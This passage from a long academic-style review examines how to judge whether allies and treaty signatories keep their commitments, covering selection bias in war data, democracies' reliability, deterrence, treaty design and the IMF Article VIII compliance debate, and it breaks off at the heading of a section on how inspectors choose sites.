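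He then used this fuller model to test whether leaving out the players' expectations does more harm than leaving out the correlation. Each time, he generated 2,000 artificial crises and fitted two simpler models to them, the ordinary selection probit and the strategic model without correlation. He repeated this 500 times for each of 15 settings, which combined three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9) with five ratios of measured to unmeasured variance in the payoffs, from one tenth to ten. He compared the predicted probabilities with the true ones at 125,000 combinations of traits.

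When the measured payoffs varied at least as much as the unmeasured ones, the strategic model came closer to the truth than the probit at every level of correlation. When they varied one third as much, it was not much worse than the probit. The probit had a clear advantage only when the unmeasured payoffs were correlated and had ten times the variance of the measured ones, so that the states knew almost nothing about each other's preferences. The probit's largest error was also greater than the strategic model's.

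The probit also estimated *ρ* poorly. As the measured payoffs became more important, the estimates shrank towards zero and varied widely between runs. An estimate of *ρ* near zero from real crises is therefore weak evidence that wars test alliances at random.

Signorino concedes that one could accuse him of favouring the strategic model he tested, because it is a special case of the model that generated the data. He replies that most theories of deterrence assume strategic behaviour. For estimating reliability, a more important limitation is that his comparison covers all the outcomes of a crisis, including whether it starts. For the second state's decision alone, which corresponds to an ally's decision to fight, the probit's average estimate was accurate in every setting, while the strategic model without correlation slightly understated the effect when the hidden causes were correlated.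 The simulations also included two variables that affected the attacker's payoffs but not the defender's, and researchers struggle to find such variables in practice.

Signorino and Tarar estimated a strategic model on crises from two earlier studies of deterrence. The model correctly predicted over 96% of the potential attackers' actions and over 93% of the outcomes in those same crises. This close fit does not show that the model would predict how allies would behave in crises that never began.

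### Are democracies better allies?

Leeds's finding that non-democratic states are more likely to violate their treaties is a good case for these methods, because other researchers have challenged it on several grounds. Those who accept it point to democracies' respect for law, stable foreign policies and concern for their reputations. The finding comes from wars that tested alliances, and a comparison based on such wars can overstate or understate the difference between democracies and non-democracies.

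Hidden selection could make a real democratic advantage look too small. Suppose 80% of democratic allies and 60% of other allies would keep their promises if challenged. Rivals know that democracies are usually dependable, so they challenge 5% of democratic alliances and 30% of the others. If *ρ* is −0.5 for both groups, the probit model implies observed rates of 42% and 36%. The advantage shrinks from 20 percentage points to 6 because the democratic alliances that rivals do challenge tend to be unusually weak.

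#### Promising less

Differences in what states promise could exaggerate democracies' advantage in honouring commitments. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, find that democracies design narrower commitments. For example, a democracy and an autocracy might each have an ally that fights ten wars, and each be willing to join five of them. If the autocracy's treaty covers all ten wars, it honours its promise 50% of the time. If the democracy's treaty covers only six, including the five it would join, it honours its promise 83% of the time, even though the two states are equally willing to fight.

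Alliances between democracies tend to last longer, which many scholars had taken as a sign of reliability. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, instead argue that these alliances last because democracies' informal commitments are weak, so democracies have the most to gain from a formal alliance. They see these commitments as weak because ordinary voters need time and effort to learn about policy, organised interest groups have an advantage over them, and each change of government can change whose interests the state serves.

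Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore looked at whether allies intervened in wars instead of how long alliances lasted, and their results supported the view that democracies are less reliable. Intervention is closer to what a threatened state cares about. But a state that makes narrow promises will tend to score worse on a measure of intervention and better on a measure of violations. In the example above, the democracy and the autocracy intervene equally often. If the democracy had joined only four of the ten wars, all among the six its treaty covered, it would have intervened less often than the autocracy but still honoured its promise more often. Leeds's finding and Gartzke and Gleditsch's can therefore both be right.

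Switching from duration to intervention does not remove selection either, because the comparison still assumes that democracies and other states face similar wars.

#### Living in quieter places

Kuo's comparison of challenged and unchallenged alliances gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since alliances never tested by war have more democratic members. Weighting tests by regime type alone would change the average honouring rate for all alliances but not the comparison between regime types, because every test of a democratic alliance would receive the same extra weight and the rate for democracies would not change. To change the comparison, the weights need to reflect something that varies among democracies, such as how dangerous their surroundings are.

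Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, argue that democracies appear more reliable because of their surroundings. Democracies cluster in regions such as Western Europe, where states have settled the disputes that once caused wars. Rivals rarely test alliances there, so members have few opportunities to break them. They also suggest that peace helps produce democracy, because a state without threatening neighbours can spend less on its army and power is less likely to concentrate in a few hands.

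Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, tested this with a split-population model. Such a model treats the data as a mixture of two groups, one whose members have practically no opportunity to renege and another whose members do. The researcher can't observe directly which group an alliance belongs to. If *π*(*z*) is the probability that an alliance in surroundings *z* is in the exposed group, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an exposed alliance with traits *x* breaks its promise, then

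$$\Pr(\text{broken})=\pi(z)\,F(x)$$

A broken alliance must have been exposed. An unbroken one may have been exposed and kept its promise, or may never have had an opportunity to break it. An ordinary regression would treat both as evidence of reliability. An invented example shows the effect:

| | Democracies | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | 100 | 100 |
| Exposed alliances | 20 | 60 |
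| Broken alliances | 5 | 15 |
| Broken, as a share of all | 5% | 15% |
| Broken, as a share of those exposed | 25% | 25% |

Democracies look three times as reliable as other regimes in the fourth row, but no more reliable in the last row. In the real data, Gibler and Nieman found no difference between democracies and other regimes after also modelling how states develop.

However, having few opportunities to renege cannot by itself explain Leeds's result, because she compared only alliances whose terms a war had already triggered. In the invented example, a comparison restricted to exposed alliances would show no difference. The regional explanation works only if democracies also face easier tests when war does trigger their commitments. Consistent with this, Nieman and Gibler report that allies are more likely to break their commitments in riskier surroundings.

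The model also has to account for why a region is peaceful. If it is peaceful partly because democracies do not fight each other, adjusting for regional peace removes part of democracy's effect in keeping alliances intact. That would matter for estimating how likely an alliance is to break, but less for estimating whether an ally would fight if called on.

Finding no difference between two groups also does not show that they are equal. In the table, five of the 20 exposed democratic alliances were broken, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47% for the rate of broken promises. A fairly large democratic advantage could go undetected in a sample of that size. The model's conclusions about democracies in quiet regions are also extrapolated from democracies in dangerous ones, since there is no direct evidence of how the first group would behave if attacked.

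Gibler and Nieman also found that alliances formed during conflict were particularly unreliable, and they call them "scraps of paper". The general reliability of alliances came mainly from agreements to coordinate among states that were already at peace. One possible reason for the difference is weaker screening, since a state that expects an attack may take whatever promise it can get. An average that includes many peacetime coordination pacts will be too optimistic for a state that signs because it feels threatened.

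A dataset of wars also misses commitments that were broken without a war. Nieman and Gibler cite France's abandonment of Czechoslovakia in 1938 against the idea that shared democracy guarantees help. Czechoslovakia gave up its border territory without a fight, so such a dataset has no entry for the episode. Weighting cannot recover this failure by a democracy to honour its commitment, because it only changes how heavily recorded cases count.

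Nieman and Gibler advise NATO's eastern members to ask for troop deployments, training and arms as well as promises. The evidence supports this at least to the extent that a government in a dangerous region should not raise its estimate of an ally's reliability much simply because the ally is a democracy.

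## Evidence from deterrence, treaty design, reputation and survey experiments

A government that can learn little from the war record can still look at how others treat its ally's promises in peacetime. Rivals decide whether to challenge the ally's partners, and other states decide how to write their treaties with the ally. Researchers can also survey the ally's voters on whether they would support a war. Most of this evidence shows what people believe about the ally, so it is informative about reliability only to the extent that those beliefs are accurate.

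### Rivals that hold back

If rivals expect an ally to fight, they should start fewer disputes with its partners. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), a Rice University summary of work by Jesse Johnson and Ashley Leeds, reports that from 1816 to 2001 other states were less likely to attack a country that had entered a defence pact. The pact did not seem to make the country more likely to attack others. Chiba and colleagues cite this work and a 2003 study by Leeds as evidence that allies deter disputes.

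Johnson, Leeds and Ahra Wu then asked which allies deter best. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) gives their results for 1816 to 2000:

| Comparison | Reduction in the chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Strong allies, compared with allies of average strength | 25% |
| Allies with similar foreign policies, compared with average similarity | 31% |
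| High peacetime military coordination, compared with low | 23% |

The result for strength is the least informative about trust. In the challenger's calculation derived earlier, deterrence depends on the probability that the ally will fight multiplied by how much its help would lower the challenger's chance of winning. A small ally that will fight with probability 0.9 and lower that chance by 0.2 reduces the challenger's expected gain by 18% of the stakes, as does a great power that will fight with probability 0.3 and lower it by 0.6. Both would deter the challenger equally, so a great power's partners may rarely be attacked even if challengers have little confidence that it would fight.

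Foreign-policy similarity is a better indicator of trust because it does not by itself make allies more effective in battle. Leeds suggests that challengers expect a like-minded ally to have more reason to fight. Peacetime coordination is harder to interpret because joint planning makes an ally's help more effective and may also signal that the ally is serious.

One finding does not fit the calculation neatly. An ally's strength mattered more when its foreign policy differed from its partner's, and similarity mattered more when the ally was weak. If challengers multiply the chance of help by its military value, strength should matter most when the ally is likely to help. Perhaps allies that are both strong and like-minded already deter almost every challenger that can be deterred, so more of either quality adds little.

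These effects also give a rough idea of how strongly rivals select their targets. A 31% reduction means targets with average allies face about 1.45 times as many disputes as targets with like-minded ones. Multiplying all three effects gives a ratio of about 2.5, which is probably too high because strength and similarity partly substitute for each other. Even that is well below the ratio of about 6.3 that Smith's explanation for broken alliances requires. Under Stoye's formula, estimated reliability after 1945 would rise from 14% to only about 26% if the odds of a test were 2.5 times as high for unreliable alliances as for reliable ones.

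This comparison is weakened because two of the three effects compare good allies with average ones rather than bad ones, rivals know things that no dataset records, and most disputes never become wars. Even so, the comparison makes it less plausible that selection by challengers explains the whole fall in the honouring rate after 1945.

It is also a reason to treat quiet years as weaker evidence of reliability. In the earlier example, 20 quiet years raised expected reliability from 0.60 to 0.81. If rivals challenged weak alliances only 1.45 times as often as strong ones (in 2.9% of years against 2%), they would raise it to 0.63.

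### Do alliances deter at all?

Some researchers doubt that defence pacts prevent conflict. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, divided history into ten-year observations, recorded whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared how often it was in conflict before and after. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* takes their results as evidence that alliances do not prevent war, and advises policymakers to judge alliances by their other benefits.

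States with allies may be in more peaceful regions than states without them, and comparing each state with its own past avoids mistaking that difference for an effect of alliances. But states often sign because they expect trouble. Suppose a state normally has a 5% chance of a dispute each year, a new threat raises this to 20%, and an alliance then lowers it to 12%. A before-and-after comparison would show the risk more than doubling, even though the alliance cut it by 40%. A ten-year window also concentrates on an alliance's first few years, so it could miss much of the effect of a pact that kept the peace for decades.

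Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their finding holds under many of the changes Kenwick and colleagues made to the research design. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* then re-analysed both teams' data, using a formal model to identify which cases could distinguish deterrence from provocation. According to the model, both teams had included cases they should have left out. The remaining evidence suggests that alliances deter when the opposing sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when they do not.

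If that is right, averaging over all alliances hides two opposite effects, and *Chicago Policy Review*'s conclusion is too strong. The result also fits the earlier point that quiet years are informative only when a rival had some motive to attack. Researchers studying whether rivals expect an alliance to be honoured should therefore look at pairs of states that have recently quarrelled.

Even a deterrent effect that everyone accepted would measure reliability only indirectly, because rivals could be deterred by a promise that the ally would in fact break. Johnson, in *Alliance treaty obligations and war intervention*, points out that the theory assumes defence pacts make members more likely to join the target of a war, and offence pacts the attacker, but that researchers had not shown this empirically.

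### Promising less

Signatories usually know more about their own intentions than their rivals do, and the wording of a treaty reveals some of what they expect. In a 2015 study of treaty design, Chiba and colleagues examined 536 alliances from 1815 to 2003, excluding pure non-aggression pacts. In 171 of them (32%), members promised only to consult each other in a crisis. Another 260 included a promise of defence, and 116 of these (45%) limited that promise, for example to a particular adversary or region, or to attacks the ally had not provoked.

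Chiba and colleagues argue that democratic leaders have more reason to be careful about what they promise, because voters can remove a leader who breaks a promise. They estimate that the chance that an alliance requires only consultation is 20% if none of its members are democracies, 35% if half are and 55% if all are. The odds that a defence pact contains limits are about 2.7 times as high if all of its members are democracies as if none are.

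Both results held when Chiba and colleagues left out NATO, all American alliances, or all Cold War alliances. However, the evidence on limits is less firm than the evidence on consultation. Few defence pacts have only democratic members, and the result on limits weakened when the measure was whether a pact had any democratic member.

The 1912 agreement between Britain and France shows how far this caution can go. Their military staffs planned for joint action, and the two governments agreed to consult in a crisis, but the text made clear that neither was committed to fight. Britain did fight alongside France in 1914. A count of promises to fight would not record this as a promise kept, nor would it have recorded a violation if Britain had stayed out.

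A simple model shows how such caution raises honouring rates. Suppose a government considers every kind of war its ally might face, all equally likely. For each kind there is a probability *y* that it would be willing to fight, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Promising to fight in one kind of war brings a benefit *g*, such as better deterrence. Breaking the promise would bring a punishment *a*, so the expected punishment is (1 − *y*)*a*. The government includes that kind of war in the treaty only if

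$$y > 1-\frac{g}{a}$$

The wars in the treaty then have values of *y* between this threshold and 1. As long as *a* is at least as large as *g*, the honouring rate is their average:

$$1-\frac{g}{2a}$$

| Punishment compared with the benefit of promising | Share of possible wars in the treaty | Honouring rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 50% |
| Twice as large | 50% | 75% |
| Four times as large | 25% | 88% |

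As in the earlier example of a democracy and an autocracy, willingness to fight is the same in every row and only the treaty's coverage changes. A partner that applied the 88% to a war outside the treaty would overestimate its chance of getting help, because the government would fight in only 37.5% of those wars.

The model assumes that punishment affects what the government promises but not whether it fights, although fear of punishment should also make governments more willing to fight. Chiba and colleagues conclude that the states most constrained by their promises also choose them most carefully, and that this makes the effect of the constraint very hard to observe. A high honouring rate for democracies could come from the constraint or from careful choice of promises. Chiba and colleagues also report that Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay, using an updated dataset, found no statistically significant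 link between democracy and violation after including other predictors, so even the high rate is in some doubt.

### Safeguards against a bad record

Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, summarise a 2012 study by Michaela Mattes, who found that alliance treaties with states that have broken their word before are more precise, link the alliance to other issues, and provide for more military institutions. Precise terms make it harder for a state to deny that its obligation has been triggered. With linked issues, a state that defaults also loses something else it values, such as trade benefits.

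This is good evidence that governments use past behaviour to judge reliability, but it makes it harder to tell whether the safeguards work. Suppose that, without safeguards, partners with a clean record keep 80% of their promises and partners with a bad record keep 50%, and that safeguards raise the second figure to 70%. If only partners with a bad record have to accept safeguards, treaties with safeguards are honoured 70% of the time and those without them 80%. The safeguards would look harmful even though they raised the second group's reliability by 20 percentage points. Medical researchers face the same problem when doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients.

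Mattes's finding is also a reason for caution with a formerly unreliable ally that has since kept a promise. The ally may have kept it because of the safeguards, in which case it could still break a promise that lacks them.

### Why states accept unreliable allies

Governments often sign agreements with states that have broken promises. Narang and LeVeck explain this by comparing alliances to investments. A state can accept a risky ally if it has others to rely on, just as an investor can safely hold a risky asset as part of a larger portfolio.

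They measured a state's unreliability by counting its past violations of two-member alliances. States violated 71 of the 272 alliances in the data (26%) between 1919 and 1989. The count includes cases where a state unilaterally declared an alliance over or broke off diplomatic relations with its partner, so it includes some withdrawals that happened before the alliance was tested. Counts of wartime behaviour omit these.

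For each past violation, a state that gained a new alliance was about 4% more likely to enter one with several members instead of one partner. In a larger alliance, the others can make up for a member that fails to help. Members' violation records were also less correlated in these alliances than in two-member ones, which reduces the risk that everyone defaults at once. Members with worse records tended to be militarily stronger, as expected if partners demand more in return for accepting more risk.

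States also seemed to hedge by signing more treaties. One additional violation by a state's least reliable partner was associated with about 5% more two-member alliances. Narang and LeVeck acknowledge that causation could run the other way. If a quarter of potential partners have broken a promise, a state with one ally has a 25% chance of having at least one such partner, and a state with five has a 76% chance. A state with many alliances would often have an ally with a bad record even if it never tried to hedge.

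The effect on treaty choice is also fairly small. A state's record of violations explains about one percentage point of the variation in whether it joins a larger alliance, compared with roughly 30 to 35 points for the whole model. Governments seem to consider reputation among many other things when they choose allies.

These choices show how partners judge a state's reliability, and those judgements may rest partly on the same incomplete record that researchers have. Narang and LeVeck note that a score of zero combines states that kept their promises with states that nobody ever asked to keep them. They try to adjust for this with controls for a state's number of alliances and its military power. But neither measures how often a state had to choose whether to keep a promise, and in the example of the hundred alliances the two kinds of clean record warranted different estimates.

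### When allies want less loyalty

Iain Henry argues in *What Allies Want* (2020) that states want an ally whose interests match their own, whereas studies of reputation usually assume that they want to see promises kept. He considers an ally unreliable if it might abandon its partner or drag it into an unwanted war. A state could therefore honour every promise and still lose the confidence of some allies.

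His main case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, which involved some of the same islands as the 1958 crisis. In September 1954 the People's Republic of China shelled Kinmen (Quemoy in American documents). The United States had not publicly promised to defend the island, and Eisenhower thought it unimportant except for its psychological effect. But Secretary of State Dulles worried that losing it would damage American prestige, and he wanted to help hold it even if the island had no substantial connection to the defence of Taiwan.

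This alarmed Britain and New Zealand, which should have welcomed it if loyalty to one ally reassures the others. Dulles had told the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that holding Kinmen against an all-out attack might require nuclear weapons, and Britain suggested that the Nationalists evacuate. Britain, New Zealand and the United States worked on a plan for New Zealand to propose a ceasefire in the United Nations Security Council. When Washington began to negotiate its defence treaty with Taiwan, Britain and New Zealand delayed the plan until they could see how Beijing would react.

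In January 1955, Chinese forces attacked the Tachen Islands and captured another island nearby. Eisenhower decided to offer to evacuate the Tachens but publicly guarantee Kinmen. Britain objected that a guarantee would encourage the Nationalists to stay. Washington could get at most possible British and New Zealand support for a plan with no public commitment to any offshore island.

Britain and New Zealand do not seem to have feared that by abandoning Kinmen, the United States would show that it might abandon them too. Their reaction is strong evidence against the idea that every broken promise damages a state's credibility everywhere. But this is only one crisis, as Henry acknowledges, and the islands were outside the treaty's stated area. An ally might react very differently if the United States abandoned territory it had clearly promised to defend.

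The case is another reason to be careful about combining all of a state's tests into one score. Other allies' statements about a decision are also a poor measure of underlying reliability, since Britain might have called the United States more reliable for withdrawing, while Taiwan would have called it less reliable.

The documents from this crisis also show that a government may not know what it would do. Dulles told Eden that Washington was keeping the Communists guessing "partly because we're guessing ourselves". If leaders have not decided how they would act, their private records may contain no firm intention.

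### Asking voters

Researchers can run survey experiments without waiting for a real crisis. They can describe an attack on a foreign country, tell a randomly chosen half of the respondents that the country is an ally, and ask everyone whether they would support sending troops. Because assignment is random, any systematic difference in support between the two groups comes from the alliance. There is also no selection into testing, because every respondent faces the test, as every signatory of a dated commitment does.

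Chiba and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Tomz and Weeks in which people supported military action much more for an ally than for a country without an alliance. Respondents said they supported it because their country should keep its promises. This suggests that a treaty can change opinion by itself. That effect is hard to isolate in the war record because states usually sign treaties with countries they already care about.

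But the experiment measures voters' opinions, not governments' decisions. Suppose a treaty raises Fearon's audience cost, the punishment at home for defaulting, from 10 to 30 in some common unit. A government that would lose a net 20 by going to war now fights, when without the treaty it would have stayed out. One that would lose 5 would have fought anyway, and one that would lose 100 still stays out. The same shift in public opinion could therefore change many decisions or very few, depending on how often the net loss from war falls between 10 and 30.

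The respondents also risk nothing by supporting a war. Chiba and colleagues note that voters want leaders to keep international promises but also dislike war, so a leader whose ally is attacked may lose support either way. Drawing on work by McGillivray and Smith, they add that voters who benefit from a broken promise may still want to replace the leader who broke it, in the hope that other countries will trust the next one. Support for a war in a survey therefore does not measure how much voters would punish a leader for staying out of it, and that punishment matters more to the leader's decision.

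Voters may also know less in a real crisis than respondents do in an experiment. Most people don't know their country's treaties in detail, and their reaction depends heavily on how politicians describe the obligation at the time. A leader who wants to stay out can claim that the trigger has not occurred or that the ally provoked the attack. *Reneging on alliances* (Xu, Quek and Souva, 2023) uses an experiment to study how far democratic leaders can reduce the costs of breaking an alliance agreement. If a leader could persuade voters to drop half of a punishment of 30, 15 would remain, and the government facing a net cost of 20 would stay out after all.

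Even with random assignment, researchers must also choose which scenarios to test. Suppose that 80% of voters would support defending an ally against a full invasion, but only 30% would support defending it over an uninhabited island. An experiment that gives both scenarios equal weight would find 55% support. If rivals mostly challenge the ally over islands, support in the crises that occur will be closer to 30%. Researchers can reduce this problem by including the disputes that rivals are most likely to start, but this requires a theory of how rivals choose disputes.

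## Compliance with monetary, arms control and other peacetime treaties

Many peacetime treaties set limits that apply every day, so researchers can check whether states comply without waiting for a war or surveying voters about a hypothetical one. They mostly find that states do comply. But this does not show that the treaties changed states' behaviour, because governments may mainly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway.

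### Easy treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states with little means of enforcing treaties may sign easy ones, so good compliance doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She finds no more mistakes at their concerts than in a district that made no cuts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

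Downs and colleagues measure difficulty by a treaty's "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose ten states plan to cut a pollutant by 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%. A treaty that requires a 10% cut will have nine compliant members even if no state changes its plans. A treaty that requires 30% starts with five, and if three more states comply because of it, its compliance rate is 80%. That is lower than the first treaty's 90%, although only the second treaty has reduced pollution.

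Deeper treaties also need stronger enforcement. Let *B* be what each side gains per period from having the treaty and *T* the extra gain from cheating for one period. If the other side responds by abandoning the treaty for *n* periods, cheating does not pay as long as

$$T \le B\,(\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^n)$$

where *δ* is the present value of one unit of benefit next period. At *δ* = 0.95, the bracket is about 1.85 for a two-period punishment and 19 for a permanent one. In Downs and colleagues' example, two states start with tariffs of 100%, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper. A 5% cut needs a punishment of two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

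Some of their evidence comes from arms control. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. They make a similar argument about the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, noting that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification.

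Some later arms treaties are harder to fit into this account. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons in Europe, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty cut warheads by 40%, with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so some of the cuts might have happened anyway. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to test, because one can reclassify almost any deep treaty as shallow by arguing that circumstances had changed.

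### The case for expecting compliance

Downs and colleagues were responding to what they call the managerial school, which holds that most compliance problems should be handled through consultation and assistance instead of punishment. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) sets out the school's reasons for expecting states to keep their treaties.

Governments have limited time for decisions, so they don't keep reassessing whether each promise is worth keeping. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it by default, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the rest. Negotiations can last years and involve many ministries, each of which can object to terms it could not accept. A treaty also changes how other countries see a later action. Without a treaty limiting missile defences, a Soviet defence system would have prompted some limited American response, whereas building the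 same system in breach of the treaty would have damaged every part of the relationship.

On this view, states comply because they negotiated a bargain that suited them, and widespread violation would be a sign of a bad bargain. Violations often come from unclear wording, lack of administrative capacity or changed circumstances. Sanctions do little about these causes, but clearer rules and technical help may remove them. A vague first agreement can also lead to more serious ones. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, agreed in 1990 to much tighter limits than they had accepted in 1987.

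Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically, and they ask how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should count against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also distinguish compliance from success. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

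Both sides think that states choose treaties they expect to keep. They disagree about whether much more demanding treaties could work without stronger punishment. Compliance rates for existing treaties cannot settle this because few of those treaties are that demanding.

The trade regime offers some evidence for Downs and colleagues' argument. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made approval of sanctions nearly automatic. Members apparently thought deeper cuts needed stronger enforcement, though one case cannot show that they were right. The managerial account is a good basis for predicting compliance with another typical treaty, but a weaker one for a treaty that requires large sacrifices.

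### Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund

The most detailed argument about whether signing changes behaviour concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest on foreign debt. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent. Until they accept, members can keep existing restrictions under transitional rules that have no time limit. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) estimates that a member had about a 50% chance of accepting within 31 years of joining.

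Simmons collected yearly data on 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years, or 26%. The others did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%. Signatories therefore complied about 74% of the time. (This may be slightly too low, since the IMF can approve temporary restrictions and Simmons counted these as violations too.)

#### Comparing similar economies

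Signatories tended to be richer and more stable, so the raw gap of 50 percentage points exaggerates the effect of signing. Simmons used a regression to compare countries with similar growth, reserves, trade conditions and recent history of restrictions. For countries that had recently lifted restrictions, the estimated chance of imposing them again was 87% without an Article VIII commitment and 69% with one. The effect was largest two years after the last restrictions, at about 27 percentage points, and had almost disappeared after six years.

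Simmons concludes that accepting Article VIII puts a government's reputation with investors at stake, which matters most while its new policy is still fragile. The inference requires the measured traits to capture everything that makes a government both more likely to accept Article VIII and less likely to restrict payments. Simmons recognises that acceptance was not random but does not model it in this part of the analysis.

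#### Correcting for screening

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) re-examined the same data to ask whether signatories complied because of their legal commitment or because of the conditions that led them to sign. IMF officials usually encouraged a country to lift its restrictions before accepting Article VIII. Consistent with this practice, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before signing. After adjusting for economic conditions, von Stein found that countries within four years of signing were no more likely to restrict payments than countries that had already signed.

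A government's commitment to open markets could explain both its policies and its decision to sign, but no dataset records that commitment. Von Stein therefore extended the selection probit to three equations: one for signing, one for restrictions among signatories and one for restrictions among other members. For signatories, the estimated correlation between the unmeasured causes of signing and those of restricting payments was −0.53, which means that governments with unmeasured reasons to sign also tended to have unmeasured reasons to keep payments free.

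Von Stein then calculated an average non-signatory's chance of restricting payments under each group's equation. Signing lowered the chance by 13 percentage points in the first year after the country lifted restrictions and had almost no effect after that. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect in the ordinary model, depending on how long ago the last restrictions were.

Like the selection probit for alliances, this model assumes jointly normal hidden causes and needs variables that affect restrictions only through signing.

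#### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that von Stein gave no theoretical reason to think the chosen variables met that condition. They also found a technical fault in a variable that von Stein had added to mark every year after the year of signing, to keep the focus on decisions made up to then. Only signatories have such years, so a value of one predicts signatory status perfectly, and the standard estimation method has no valid solution.

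They also disputed that selection explained the difference between the two studies. When they kept von Stein's other modelling choices but set the hidden correlations to zero, the estimated effect one year after the last restrictions was 16 points. Letting the correlations vary lowered it only to 13 points. Most of the fall from Simmons's figure came from other modelling choices, especially how each model adjusted for the time since the last restrictions.

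Simmons and Hopkins made their own estimate using **matching**, which compares each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. For each six-year period in which a country signed in the fifth year, they looked for a country that had imposed restrictions in the same number of the first four years and resembled the signatory in other ways, including openness to capital flows and membership of the trade regime, which they used as signs of political will. They matched 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the same year and 24.2 in the next. The 95% confidence interval just includes zero for the signing year and runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points for the next.

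Matching replaces von Stein's assumptions about hidden causes with the assumption that no important hidden differences remain. That assumption is doubtful here because the IMF generally did not let countries accept Article VIII while they had restrictions. In one of the matched datasets, 66% of the signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed. Most of these had to decide to lift them at about the time of signing, and their matched partners may have made no such decision. Matching countries on the previous four years cannot account for a policy change in the fifth year.

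Simmons and Hopkins argue that compliance in anticipation of a treaty is part of its effect, so they could answer that governments lifted the restrictions because they wanted to sign. If so, von Stein underestimates the treaty's effect by treating early reform as evidence of screening. Von Stein considers this possibility but notes that restrictions became more common again after the year of signing, which is odd for governments trying to build a reputation. The yearly data do not show why a government reformed.

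| Analysis | Reduction in the chance of restrictions | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 50 points | Signatories and others are otherwise alike |
| Simmons | 18 points, peaking at 27 | Measured traits capture all relevant differences |
| Von Stein | 13 points in the first year, then almost none | Hidden causes are jointly normal; some variables affect only signing |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24 points in the year after signing | Matched countries have no important hidden differences |

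The four figures estimate slightly different effects because they cover slightly different groups and years. Signing probably made restrictions less likely for a year or two after a country lifted them. I am less sure of the exact size of this effect, and neither Simmons nor von Stein found a large effect that lasted.

#### Whether signatories comply and whether signing matters

Simmons and Hopkins point out that a treaty can both screen which states join and constrain what they do afterwards, as democracies' alliances may do. How much each effect contributes matters more to some people than to others.

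An investor choosing between countries mainly needs to know how often signatories keep payments free. On average they did so 74% of the time, which is useful to know even if the treaty had no effect on them. An IMF official trying to persuade a reluctant government to sign needs to know whether signing changes behaviour. After signing, a typical non-signatory would still restrict payments about 76% of the time if the whole 50-point gap came from screening, but 26% of the time if it all came from the treaty.

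By recruiting reluctant governments, the official could also make the investor's estimate worse. If compliance is high mainly because the governments that sign were already likely to comply, these recruits will lower the compliance rate and make an Article VIII commitment a weaker sign of good policy.

### Violations that nobody sees

Restrictions on foreign payments are fairly easy to observe, because banks and importers notice them and the IMF publishes data on them. A government that builds too many missiles can try to hide them. If violations occur at rate *v* and inspections detect each one with probability *d*, then, ignoring false alarms,

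$$\text{recorded rate}=v\times d$$

Suppose inspectors visit 100 randomly chosen sites, find violations at two, and would detect half of all violations at the sites they visit. The recorded rate is 2%, but the best estimate of the true rate is 0.02 / 0.5, or 4%. If the country has 1,000 sites, the estimate is about 40 sites with violations.

With only two detections, the 95% confidence interval for the recorded rate is roughly 0.5% to 7%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Even if inspectors had found no violations, a true rate of up to about 6% would still be plausible. These figures also assume that *d* is known. If inspectors detect only one violation in five, the same two detections imply a rate of 10%. Inspectors can estimate *d* by staging violations in exercises, but a state hiding a real violation may conceal it better than the people who designed the exercise.

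Detection can be low, as it was under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. According to Downs and colleagues, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and an Italian cruiser did the same. They cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations at the time. If so, *d* was below one half. Domestic politics also discouraged a response to the violations that officials knew about or suspected.

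### How inspectors choose sites

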